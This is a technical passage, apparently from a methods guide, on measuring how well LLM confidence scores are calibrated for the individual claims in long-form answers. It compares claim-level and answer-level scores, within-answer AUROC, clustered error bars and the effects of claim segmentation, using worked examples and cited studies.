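The typical gaps are square roots of the average squared errors that Liu and Wu report. Ordinary Platt scaling made the confidences almost perfectly calibrated overall but left one group off by about 24 percentage points. Accounting for groups reduced that to 8 points. The worst of 77 groups will always look somewhat bad by chance, but that was true for both methods on the same data, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

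A second group-aware method repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, and shifts the confidences there by the average error. For the same claims, the typical gap in the worst group was 0.12 with this method, compared with 0.28 with ordinary binned recalibration.

Accounting for groups did not always reduce the error over all claims. When Llama rated its own confidence in each claim, ordinary Platt scaling had a slightly lower error than the group-aware version. In the worst group, the group-aware version was again far better, with a typical gap of 0.09 compared with 0.26 for ordinary scaling.

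Adding groups also lowered the Brier score in the table by 0.009, almost entirely by improving resolution. The reliability term fell by less than 0.0001, and uncertainty did not change because the claims are the same. Recalibration that uses only the confidence must give two claims at 0.70 the same new value. If it also uses the group, it can give one of them 0.93 and the other 0.47, as it would for the famous and obscure people above. That change alone would lower the Brier score of the recalibrated running example from 0.180 to 0.163.

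Multicalibration covers only the groups that the tester lists. Liu and Wu suggest that biographies of local politicians may contain more errors than those of national leaders, but they based their groups on Wikidata attributes, not fame, so their results don't show how large the gaps were for obscure people. A tester could measure this by adding groups based on the length of each person's Wikipedia page or how many people view it.

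## Claim-level and answer-level scores

The scores so far have treated the 100 claims in the running example as one pool. The claims come from 10 answers, though, and the errors are not spread evenly among them. This table shows how many claims are true out of the total at each confidence:

| Answer | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Share true | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | – | 1.0 | 0.93 |
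| 2 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | – | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 7 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
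| All | 42 of 50 | 21 of 30 | 9 of 20 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Three answers contain no errors, while most of the claims in answers 9 and 10 are false.

### Ways to combine claims

*Pooling* counts every claim once, whichever answer it came from, which gives long answers more weight than short ones. A pooled ECE shows how far to trust the confidence of a claim chosen at random from the whole test.

*Averaging by answer* gives every answer the same total weight. It describes a claim from a randomly chosen answer, which is closer to the experience of someone who reads one answer at a time. Pooling and averaging can give errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.8. It writes one answer with 30 claims, of which 27 are true, and another with 5 claims, of which 2 are true. The pooled share of true claims is 29/35, or 0.83, so the model looks slightly underconfident.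 The shares for the two answers are 0.9 and 0.4, which average 0.65, so by this measure the model looks overconfident by 0.15.

To average by answer, a tester should weight each claim by 1 divided by the number of claims in its answer, then compute a single ECE over all the claims. Averaging a separate ECE for each answer works badly because an ECE based on ten or so claims is mostly noise.

A tester can also turn the claim confidences $p_1$ to $p_n$ into one confidence for the whole answer:

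$$p_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad p_{\text{min}} = \min_i p_i \qquad p_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The mean confidence across an answer's claims is a prediction of the share that are true, and the tester compares it with the actual share. If each claim's confidence is the right probability, the mean equals the expected share of true claims, even if the errors are correlated.

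The minimum and the product of the claim scores concern the chance that the whole answer is true, so the tester compares them with a label that is 1 only if every claim is true. The minimum is an upper limit on that chance, because an answer can't be more likely to be entirely true than its least likely claim. The product equals the chance only if the errors are independent. For ten claims at 0.95, the product is 0.60, but the actual chance would be 0.95 if the claims were always all true or all false together, and 0.50 if no answer contained more than one error.

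In the running example, three of the ten answers are entirely true. Adding up the lowest claim confidence in each answer gives an expected 5.9 entirely true answers, while adding up the products of the claim confidences gives 1.6. Overconfidence should make the products too high, so their low total suggests that false claims cluster in the same answers. The pattern is clearer after the confidences are recalibrated to 0.84, 0.70 and 0.45, the share of claims that are true at each level, because the products then add up to only 0.5.

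Some methods address the whole answer without multiplying anything. They delete doubtful claims until the remaining ones are probably all true. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) and Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, both use a technique called conformal prediction for this. With 99 labelled answers and a tolerated risk of 10%, it works as follows:

1. For each answer, record the highest confidence that the model gave to an unsupported claim. An answer without unsupported claims gets the lowest possible value.
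2. Sort the 99 values from highest to lowest and take the tenth as the cutoff.
3. In new answers, keep only the claims with a confidence above the cutoff.

At most nine of the 99 labelled answers would still contain an unsupported claim. A new answer from the same source has at most a 10% chance of containing one. This bound holds however the claims within an answer are related, because the method uses one number per answer.

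The method can discard most of the supported claims. Rahali and colleagues tested it on biographies, using agreement among several models as the measure of confidence. On average, the share of answers without unsupported claims exceeded all six of their targets, but the method kept only 1.7% to 9.8% of the supported claims. It also left 30% to 75% of the answers empty, which count as successes because they contain no unsupported claims.

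### Good scores at one level and bad scores at the other

A model can be calibrated on whole answers without being calibrated on individual claims, and vice versa. Two small cases prove this, both of which assume unlimited data and take an answer's confidence to be the mean confidence of its claims.

In one case, every answer contains these two claims:

| Confidence | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|
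| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 too high |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 too low |

In one example, every answer makes two claims. The model gives the first a confidence of 0.9, but such claims are true only 50% of the time. It gives the second a confidence of 0.5, and such claims are true 90% of the time. Every answer then has a confidence of (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7, and on average 0.7 of its claims are true, so the answer-level expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. The claim-level ECE is 0.4, because the confidence for each kind of claim is off by 0.4. A reader who checked the less confident claim first would start with the one more likely to be true.

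In the other case, there are equal numbers of two kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Claims | Mean confidence | Mean share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two at 0.8, each true 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | One at 0.8, true 60% of the time, and one at 0.4, true 40% of the time | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Two-thirds of the claims given a confidence of 0.8 are in answers of kind A, so the share of these claims that are true is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. Among claims given 0.4, the share is 0.4, so the claim-level ECE is 0. But the model is underconfident by 0.1 about answers of kind A and overconfident by 0.1 about answers of kind B, so the answer-level ECE is 0.1.

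The second result requires claims with the same confidence to be true at different rates in different answers. Suppose instead that claims with confidence $p$ are true at the same rate, $c(p)$, in every answer. The expected gap for an answer is then the average of $c(p_i) - p_i$ over its claims. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so with answers of equal length, the answer-level ECE cannot exceed the claim-level ECE. It is smaller whenever overconfident and underconfident claims offset each other.

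### Atomic and macro calibration in seven models

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the two levels most directly. It defines *atomic* calibration in the usual way for single claims, with labels of 0 or 1. Its *macro* calibration applies the same condition to whole answers, where the label is the share of claims that are true. An answer with a confidence of 0.7 is unlikely to have exactly 70% of its claims true, so the condition makes sense only as an average over answers. The paper's answer-level ECE therefore compares the mean confidence in each bin with the mean share of true claims.

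The researchers tested seven open models released in 2023 and 2024, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3, two of Mistral and three of Qwen2. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered 1,140 questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and described 7,917 subjects that users had asked chatbots about (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results.

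Five methods were used to assign each claim a confidence score. Two compared the claim with 20 more answers to the same prompt. One of these took the share of all 20 that supported the claim, and the other excluded answers that didn't mention the claim's subject. Two more methods used P(True), one with information about the topic and one without. The fifth used the model's rating from 0 to 10. An answer's confidence was the mean confidence of its claims.

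These are the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies:

| Source of the confidence | ECE, claims | ECE, answers | Brier, claims | Brier, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all answers | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.033 |
| Agreement, ignoring silent answers | 0.374 | 0.358 | 0.373 | 0.181 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.339 | 0.137 |
| P(True), with topic | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.358 | 0.173 |
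| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.290 | 0.117 |

Agreement across all 20 answers was by far the best calibrated at both levels. On the other two data sets, the ratings had a lower claim-level ECE than agreement, at 0.035 against 0.085 on LongFact and 0.053 against 0.111 on WildHallu. But agreement separated true claims from false ones better, so the two methods had nearly equal Brier scores there.

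The larger model's ratings were better calibrated, but model size hardly affected the calibration of agreement. On biographies, the ratings' claim-level ECE fell from 0.268 for Llama 3 8B to 0.106 for the 70B version, while agreement gave 0.100 for both. Combining agreement with the ratings, and giving weight to how far they differed, lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B to 0.041. Agreement gives similar results for newer models. When Bouchard and colleagues measured it by entailment on biographies, the claim-level ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.15 for five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

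Claim confidences were also useful for judging whole answers. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, the average of the agreement scores had an ECE of 0.056, compared with 0.368 to 0.451 for four methods that assign one confidence directly to an answer.

The paper concludes that models that seem well calibrated on whole answers perform poorly on single claims. In its main results, for three of the models, the answer-level ECE was lower than the claim-level ECE in 41 of 45 combinations of model, data set and method, and the answer-level Brier score was lower in all 45. But much of this difference would appear regardless of the models' knowledge.

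### How much of the difference is arithmetic

For the Brier score, the direction of the difference is guaranteed. Take an answer with $n$ claims, mean confidence $\bar{p}$ and share true $\bar{y}$. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 = (\bar{p}-\bar{y})^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(p_i-y_i)-(\bar{p}-\bar{y})\big]^2$$

The left side is the claim-level Brier score for that answer, and the first term on the right is the answer-level score. The last term is the variation of the errors within the answer. It can't be negative, so when answers have equal length, the answer-level score is never higher than the claim-level score. In the running example, the claim-level score of 0.1885 is the sum of an answer-level score of 0.0313 and a within-answer variation of 0.1572.

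Scoring whole answers instead of individual claims lowers the Brier score even for a model with no information about which claims are true. On average, 47.5% of the claims in Llama 3 8B's biographies were true. If a model gave every claim a confidence of 0.475, its claim-level Brier score would be 0.249. With 32 claims per answer and independent errors, its answer-level score would be 0.249 / 32, or 0.008.

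The fall in ECE from 0.100 to 0.056 is not guaranteed in the same way, but cancellation alone could produce it. For example, an invented model writes 32 claims per answer and gives each a confidence of 0.9 or 0.1. Of the claims at 0.9, 80% are true, and of those at 0.1, 20% are true, so both confidences are too extreme by 0.1. One group, half of the answers, has 25 claims at 0.9 and 7 at 0.1 in each answer, and the other group has the reverse. Errors also cluster by answer, because within each group, every claim's chance of being true is 0.16 higher than usual in half of the answers and 0.16 lower in the rest.

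| Score | Llama 3 8B, agreement | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, claims | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| ECE, answers | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Brier, claims | 0.178 | 0.170 |
| Brier, answers | 0.033 | 0.033 |

An answer with 25 claims at 0.9 confidence has a mean confidence of 0.725, and on average 0.669 of its claims are true, a gap of 0.056. The gap remains because underconfidence about the other 7 claims offsets only part of the overconfidence about the 25. The match shows that scores like Llama's can come from a model that has a single flaw and is no better at judging whole answers than at judging claims, but it doesn't prove that Llama's scores arose this way.

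The two levels sometimes barely differ because few errors cancel. Agreement that ignores silent answers had an ECE of 0.374 for claims and 0.358 for answers, probably because it was too high for nearly every kind of claim, leaving few underestimates to offset the overestimates.

It is fairer to compare each score with that of a constant forecast at the same level. For the invented model, always stating 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 for claims and 0.058 for answers. The model's own scores of 0.170 and 0.033 are 32% and 43% lower, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw scores.

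### An answer's correctness as a distribution

A single confidence score for a long answer is ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that 70% could mean a 70% chance that the answer is completely correct, or certainty that 70% of it is correct. They instead ask for a probability for each possible degree of correctness, so that a model can be "x% confident that this answer is y% correct".

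These probabilities are obtained in two main ways. The model can grade its own answer several times, usually on a scale of 0 to 5, and the share of times it gives each grade is that grade's probability. Or the model can write more answers to the same question, and the similarities between the original answer and the others form the distribution. For three of the four data sets, GPT-4 grades how correct the answer actually is. For the fourth, QAMPARI, the answer's list is compared with a reference list.

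For each grade $s$, Huang and colleagues compute an ordinary ECE for the statement "this answer deserves grade $s$". They then average over the grades, weighting each by how often it occurs:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} P(Y = s)\,\text{ECE}_s$$

ECE-M distinguishes between cases that have the same mean. Suppose that exactly 70% of every answer is correct. One model assigns a probability of 1 to that grade, while another gives each answer a 70% chance of being completely correct and a 30% chance of being completely wrong. Both distributions have a mean of 0.7, so both models have an answer-level ECE of 0. But the first model has an ECE-M of 0 and the second has an ECE-M of 1, because the second assigns no probability to the only grade that occurs.

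ECE-M ignores the distance between grades, so predicting 4 when the grade is 5 costs as much as predicting 0. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between expected and actual grades, and a selective F1 score for how well the confidences pick out good answers. These are averages over five models on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

| Source of the confidence | ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 |
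|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.282 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Repeated yes-or-no self-evaluation | 0.328 | 0.142 | 0.576 |
| Repeated self-grading | 0.290 | 0.163 | 0.585 |
| Similarity to other answers | 0.183 | 0.468 | 0.616 |

The probability of a long answer's words is so small that the first method puts almost all its confidence on the lowest grade. It can't identify a single good answer, yet its ECE-M is lower than that of both self-evaluation methods. Here too, a method can have a low calibration error without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

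The distribution describes how much of an answer is wrong but not which part. GPT-4's grades can also cover qualities such as relevance and coherence, so they don't measure only the share of true claims. To derive a distribution from claim confidences, a tester would have to know how the errors are related. If ten claims each have a 0.8 chance of being true, the expected number of true claims is 8 however the errors are related, but the standard deviation is 1.3 if the claims are independent and 2.1 if the correlation between each pair is 0.2.

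### Ranking claims within one answer

A pooled AUROC compares true and false claims from the whole test, including pairs from different answers. A *within-answer AUROC* compares a true claim only with false claims from the same answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the relation between them, here written for claims:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

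The weight $\lambda$ is the share of true–false pairs in which both claims come from the same answer. In the running example, that is 146 of the 2,016 pairs, or 7%. The AUROC is 0.54 for those pairs and 0.70 for the rest, which gives the pooled figure of 0.69. The model's confidences separate good answers from bad ones fairly well but are little help in finding the errors inside an answer.

A method's pooled AUROC can even rise when its scores stop distinguishing between claims in the same answer. If every claim in the running example receives the mean confidence of its answer, the pooled AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.82, but the within-answer AUROC is exactly 0.5 because all the claims in an answer are tied. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of the same effect when a test combines data sets of different difficulty, and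 adds that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods. It averages the results of the separate data sets instead.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well confidence scores separate correct from incorrect responses, using repeated responses to maths and science questions. They scored each response by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were, using several formulas. With an entropy-based formula, the AUROC averaged over five models and three data sets was 0.707 for all pairs of responses but only 0.509 for pairs answering the same question. About 99% of all pairs combined different questions, so the 0.707 almost entirely reflected which questions were easy. With a better formula, the figures were 0.799 and 0.583.

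Those tests concern whole responses. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) examines parts of a single long output. It tested more than 50 models on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a program can check every element. For many of the models, the AUROC within one output was between 0.45 and 0.7. Matrix elements are not factual claims, but because their labels are exact, a faulty judge cannot explain the low AUROC.

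Which AUROC to use depends on the task. An editor choosing which claims to check across hundreds of answers benefits from knowing which answers are bad, so the pooled AUROC is appropriate. A reader with one answer needs the within-answer AUROC. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), a study of scores for physical exercises, likewise concludes that neither pooled nor within-person AUROC is always right.

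Within-answer AUROC can only be computed for answers that contain both true and false claims. Answers 1 to 3 in the running example have no false claims, so the result comes from the other seven. Weighting those seven equally also gives 0.54, but the two weightings can give different results when some answers have many more pairs than others.

Accurate models make few errors, which leaves little data for testing whether confidence scores rank true claims above false ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 100 biography claims, of which 83 were supported, 5 were contradicted and 12 had too little evidence. The pooled AUROC was 0.884, which the paper treats as descriptive because only five claims were false. A within-answer AUROC could have used at most five biographies, because each biography would need both a true and a false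 claim.

The terms "macro" and "micro" don't reliably indicate which comparison a paper made. Amit and colleagues call the pooled AUROC "macro" and the within-answer one "micro". *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses "macro-average" for the mean of the AUROCs calculated within each problem. In *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (2022), a paper on assigning diagnosis codes to medical documents, "micro" means pooling all the predictions. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) has a "micro-AUC" that is explicitly not the pooled AUROC. In the comparison of atomic and macro calibration, "macro" refers to scores for whole answers. A tester should avoid both words and state which pairs the score compares.

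### Fewer independent claims than there seem to be

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* points out that $N$ answers with $M$ claims each provide $MN$ data points for a claim-level score. If errors cluster within an answer, those data points carry less information than $MN$ independent ones. Errors can cluster because the subject is obscure or because, as Amit and colleagues found, early mistakes make later ones more likely.

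Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the labels of two claims from the same answer, and let every answer have $m$ claims. Each claim's label varies partly on its own and partly together with the $m-1$ others in its answer. This multiplies the variance of the share true by the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 100 claims carry as much information about the base rate as about 36 independent claims (100 / 2.8). The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, rises from $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28/100}$ = 0.045 to 0.045 × $\sqrt{2.8}$ = 0.075. The 95% interval for the base rate widens from 0.63–0.81 to 0.57–0.87.

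In practice, a tester doesn't need to estimate the correlation first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. For labels $y_{i,c}$, where $c$ is the answer and $i$ the claim, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{i,c}-\bar{y})(y_{j,c}-\bar{y})}$$

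Here SE is the ordinary standard error and $N$ is the total number of claims. The added sum runs over pairs of claims from the same answer. If both labels in a pair tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For the ten answers in the running example, the formula gives 0.075, because the correlation within those answers is almost exactly 0.2.

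Miller also compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three real evaluations. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages, but only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

The design effect also depends on the score. In the running example, the model's average overconfidence is 0.09, with an ordinary standard error of 0.042 and a clustered one of 0.048. The design effect is only 1.3 because the confidences are lower in the worse answers, which accounts for part of the clustering. Using the clustered standard error still changes the conclusion, because the ordinary 95% interval (0.01 to 0.17) excludes zero and the clustered one (slightly below zero to 0.18) includes it. Even the clustered interval is probably too narrow, since the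 formula is reliable only with many more than ten answers.

Clustering also raises the ECE that a calibrated model gets by chance. With a correlation of 0.2 and the same mix of confidences in every answer, its ECE on this test would average about 0.06, compared with 0.05 for independent claims.

### Resampling whole answers

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but useful for more complicated estimates, which include ECE and AUROC. To allow for clustering, the tester resamples answers instead of claims:

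1. Draw ten answers at random from the ten in the test, allowing repeats, and keep all the claims of each answer drawn.
2. Recompute the whole score from these claims, including the base rate and any bins that depend on the data.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the draw includes an answer twice, a within-answer AUROC should treat the copies as two separate answers. To compare two methods, the tester should use the same draws for both, so that neither gets an easier set of answers by chance.

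The choice of what to resample can greatly change the interval around a score. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether a model recognised passages from books it might have been trained on. For one model, the AUROC for single paragraphs was 0.63, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.65 from resampling paragraphs. The AUROC for book averages was 0.79, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.96 from resampling both books and paragraphs. The intervals differ partly because the scores differ, but also because resampling only paragraphs treats thousands of paragraphs from a limited number of books as independent.

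Sometimes the answer is still too small a unit to resample. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasts for clinical assessments, resampled patients. An earlier version had resampled pairs of days, which kept the items on each form together but ignored that pairs from the same patient are related. Similarly, if a test includes five answers about Marie Curie, the tester should draw or leave out all five together. Software such as *evalci* (2026) provides clustered standard errors and bootstraps for model evaluations.

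Resampling by answer does not remove the upward bias that chance gaps and duplicates give a bootstrapped ECE.

Adding answers improves an estimate of the base rate more than making answers longer. If claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, ten answers provide at most as much information about the base rate as 50 independent claims, however many claims each answer contains. A hundred answers with one claim each provide as much as 100 independent claims. But a test of within-answer ranking needs several claims from each answer, because a single claim has nothing to be compared with.

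## How claim segmentation changes the result

In the running example, one segmenter split ten answers into 100 claims. Another could split the same text into 75 or 150, and the scores would change.

### Splitting claims

Suppose a new segmenter splits each of the 50 claims at 0.95 in two, and both halves keep the confidence and label of the original. There are now 100 claims at 0.95, of which 84 are true, and 150 claims in all. The gap at each confidence is the same as before, but ECE weights the gaps by the number of claims:

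$$\frac{100 \times 0.11 + 30 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.10}{150} = 0.097$$

The ECE rises from 0.090 to 0.097 because the claims with the largest gap now make up two-thirds of the test instead of half. Splitting the claims at 0.75 instead would lower it to 0.081. The ECE is an average of the gaps, so as long as the gaps don't change, it stays between the smallest (0.05) and the largest (0.11), however finely the segmenter splits the claims.

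The apparent strength of the evidence changes much more. Earlier, the chance that a calibrated model would have so few true claims at 0.95 was about three in a thousand. A tester who mistook the 100 halves for independent claims would put that chance at about four in a hundred thousand. But the two halves of a claim always share a label here, so splitting the claims adds no new information.

In real text, the two halves of a split claim often have different labels. "She died in Paris in 1934" is false as one claim, but splitting it gives a false claim about the place and a true one about the year. Suppose each of the eight false claims at 0.95 has one true half and one false half. Then 92 of the 100 halves are true, the gap at 0.95 shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03, and the ECE falls to 0.043. Splitting the claims this way can therefore raise the ECE slightly or halve it, depending on whether the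 false claims are false in both halves or only one.

### Joining claims

A segmenter that joins two claims with "and" produces a claim that is true only if both parts are. If two claims at 0.95 are each true 84% of the time and their errors are independent, the pair is true 0.84 × 0.84 = 71% of the time. If the tester leaves the confidence at 0.95, the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.24. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.90, and the gap is still 0.20. Other relations between the errors give other gaps:

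| Errors in the two claims | Pairs true | Gap if confidence stays at 0.95 | Gap if confidences are multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always occur together | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Independent | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Never occur together | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Claims from the same answer usually fall between the top two rows. In the running example, if we randomly pair claims given 0.95 confidence within each answer, both claims are true in about 73% of pairs, because the errors cluster in the worse answers.

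Joining two claims into one can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. If claims given 0.95 confidence were true 95% of the time, independently of one another, both claims in a pair would be true about 90% of the time. A tester who left the pair's confidence at 0.95 would measure overconfidence of about 0.05.

The effect of joining two claims depends on how confidence is measured. If nine of ten repeated answers support the claim about Paris and eight support the claim about 1934, at most eight can support both, so agreement on the joined claim can't exceed agreement on either part. The geometric mean of token probabilities for two spans placed end to end lies between the means of the two parts, so it can be higher than the less certain part's, even though the joined claim is no more likely to be true than that part. A model that states its confidence as a number may give a lower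 number for a longer claim, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Some extracted claims are hardly worth checking, such as "Marie Curie was a person". Suppose a segmenter adds five of these to each answer, all true and all with a confidence of 1. Their confidence matches their accuracy, so the ECE falls to 0.060. The AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.81 because each trivial claim outranks every false one. Neither change helps a reader decide which of the original 100 claims to check. A model can improve its own scores in the same way by writing easy claims.

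Repeated claims are harder to spot because they often overlap instead of matching exactly. Bouchard and colleagues gave their segmenter an example sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. The list of claims to imitate contains these three:

- Collins was the Command Module Pilot.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.

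If a model got only the year wrong, one of these claims would be false. If it named the wrong mission, two would be false, and if it got his role wrong, all three would be. So a single mistake can count once, twice or three times, depending on when the segmenter adds the wrong detail. In the running example, listing one of the false 0.95-confidence claims three times raises the ECE to 0.107, a larger increase than splitting all 50 claims caused.

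This table compares the cuts. The row for joined claims assumes independent errors and an unchanged confidence:

| Change to the running example | Claims | Share true | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.72 | 0.090 | 0.189 | 0.69 |
| Claims at 0.95 split, halves share a label | 150 | 0.76 | 0.097 | 0.175 | 0.66 |
| Claims at 0.95 split, errors affect one half | 150 | 0.81 | 0.043 | 0.127 | 0.76 |
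| Claims at 0.95 joined in pairs | 75 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.243 | 0.61 |
| 50 trivial claims added | 150 | 0.81 | 0.060 | 0.126 | 0.81 |
| One false claim listed three times | 102 | 0.71 | 0.107 | 0.203 | 0.66 |

Changing the segmentation can improve one score and worsen others. When the halves share a label, the ECE and AUROC get worse but the Brier score improves, because the claims at 0.95 have the lowest Brier score of the three groups and have more weight in the average.

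A tester can remove most of the reweighting by giving every sentence the same total weight and dividing it equally among the sentence's claims. If each claim in the running example came from its own sentence, each half would count as half a claim, and the ECE would return to 0.090 when the halves share a label. Weighting can't undo changes in the labels, so the weighted ECE is still 0.050 when the errors affect only one half.

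### How much segmenters differ

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the choice of segmenter affects factuality scores. They used six methods to split biographies of 500 people, written by 12 models, into claims. Five methods prompted GPT-3.5 with different instructions and examples. The sixth extracted claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence and used GPT-3.5 only to turn them into readable English. Depending on the method, the average biography contained between 20 and 44 claims, and the average FActScore, which is based on the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, ranged from 24% to 35%.

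The number of claims does not explain that range. The methods that produced 20 and 44 claims per biography both gave an average score of 33.0%. The score of 24% came from the grammatical method, which often misstated the text. It extracted the claim that "the bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, and it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". About 14% of its claims did not follow from their source sentences, compared with 2% to 6% for the other methods.

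These mistakes changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4 scored highest with the five prompted methods, but ChatGPT scored highest with the grammatical one. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding claims that the original sentence does not support. Doing so raised the average scores, but they still ranged from 28% to 38%, and ChatGPT still scored higher than GPT-4 with the grammatical method.

Wanner and colleagues compare segmenters directly by counting how many claims per biography follow from the original text. Their own method had the highest count, 42. Its examples draw on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements are built from simple facts about the properties of things and the relations between them. Finer splitting raises the count, but so does repetition, and a segmenter that listed every claim twice would double its score. When they read sample outputs, they found that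 two of the other methods produced many overlapping claims like those about Collins.

Fine splitting can also remove information that a claim needs. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the segmenter keeps only "France has a population of 64.5 million", a judge who finds a figure that includes the overseas departments may call the claim false, and the model would get a label of 0 for something it did not say. But if the segmenter keeps the whole sentence as one claim, a wrong year makes the claim false even if the population figure is right.

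TriQua separates the core statement from its qualifiers but keeps them attached for checking. The sentence about France has one core statement and two qualifiers, the date and the exclusion. Each of the three counts as one unit, so a wrong year would leave two correct. TriQua also merges repeated units. If a sentence states that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there, the segmenter may attach "played for Corinthians" to both trophies, but the score counts it once.

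On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human factuality scores by about 8 percentage points on average. Scores from VeriScore, an earlier method that keeps qualifiers inside the claim, differed by about 9 points. TriQua was closer to the human scores with all five models used to run the test, but always by less than one point. The human scores came from counting small separate facts, which may favour a method that counts similarly.

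Neither study measured calibration. Their results show how much the share of true claims can change, but not how the confidences would change with it. If a test gives every flat statement a confidence of 1, however, the ECE is 1 minus the share of true claims. Under that rule, the ECE of GPT-4's biographies in Wanner and colleagues' data would range from roughly 0.44 to 0.64, depending only on the segmenter. For TriQua's units, a tester would need a separate confidence for each qualifier, such as the probability that 2026 is the right year for that population figure.

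### The same answers cut into sentences and claims

Bouchard and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured the calibration of the same answers by sentence and by claim. Five models each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about science and geography. A program split each answer into about five sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into 22 to 32 claims. Depending on the model and data set, 65% to 79% of the claims were true, but only 35% to 58% of the sentences were, because one false part can make a whole sentence false.

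Errors tended to fall in the same sentences. For Llama 4's biographies, the test scored about three claims per sentence, and 69% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about 33% of the sentences would have been entirely true, but the judge accepted 41%. On the science and geography questions, the same calculation gives 26%, but the judge accepted 54%. Overlapping claims and differences in sentence length probably explain part of the excess.

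The change of unit affected the methods for obtaining confidence in very different ways. These are the ranges of ECE across the five models' biographies:

| Source of the confidence | ECE, claims | ECE, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Support from ten other answers | 0.10–0.15 | 0.13–0.17 |
| Phrase that the model chose | 0.09–0.23 | 0.28–0.48 |
| Identical answers to a question about the unit | 0.32–0.44 | 0.09–0.20 |

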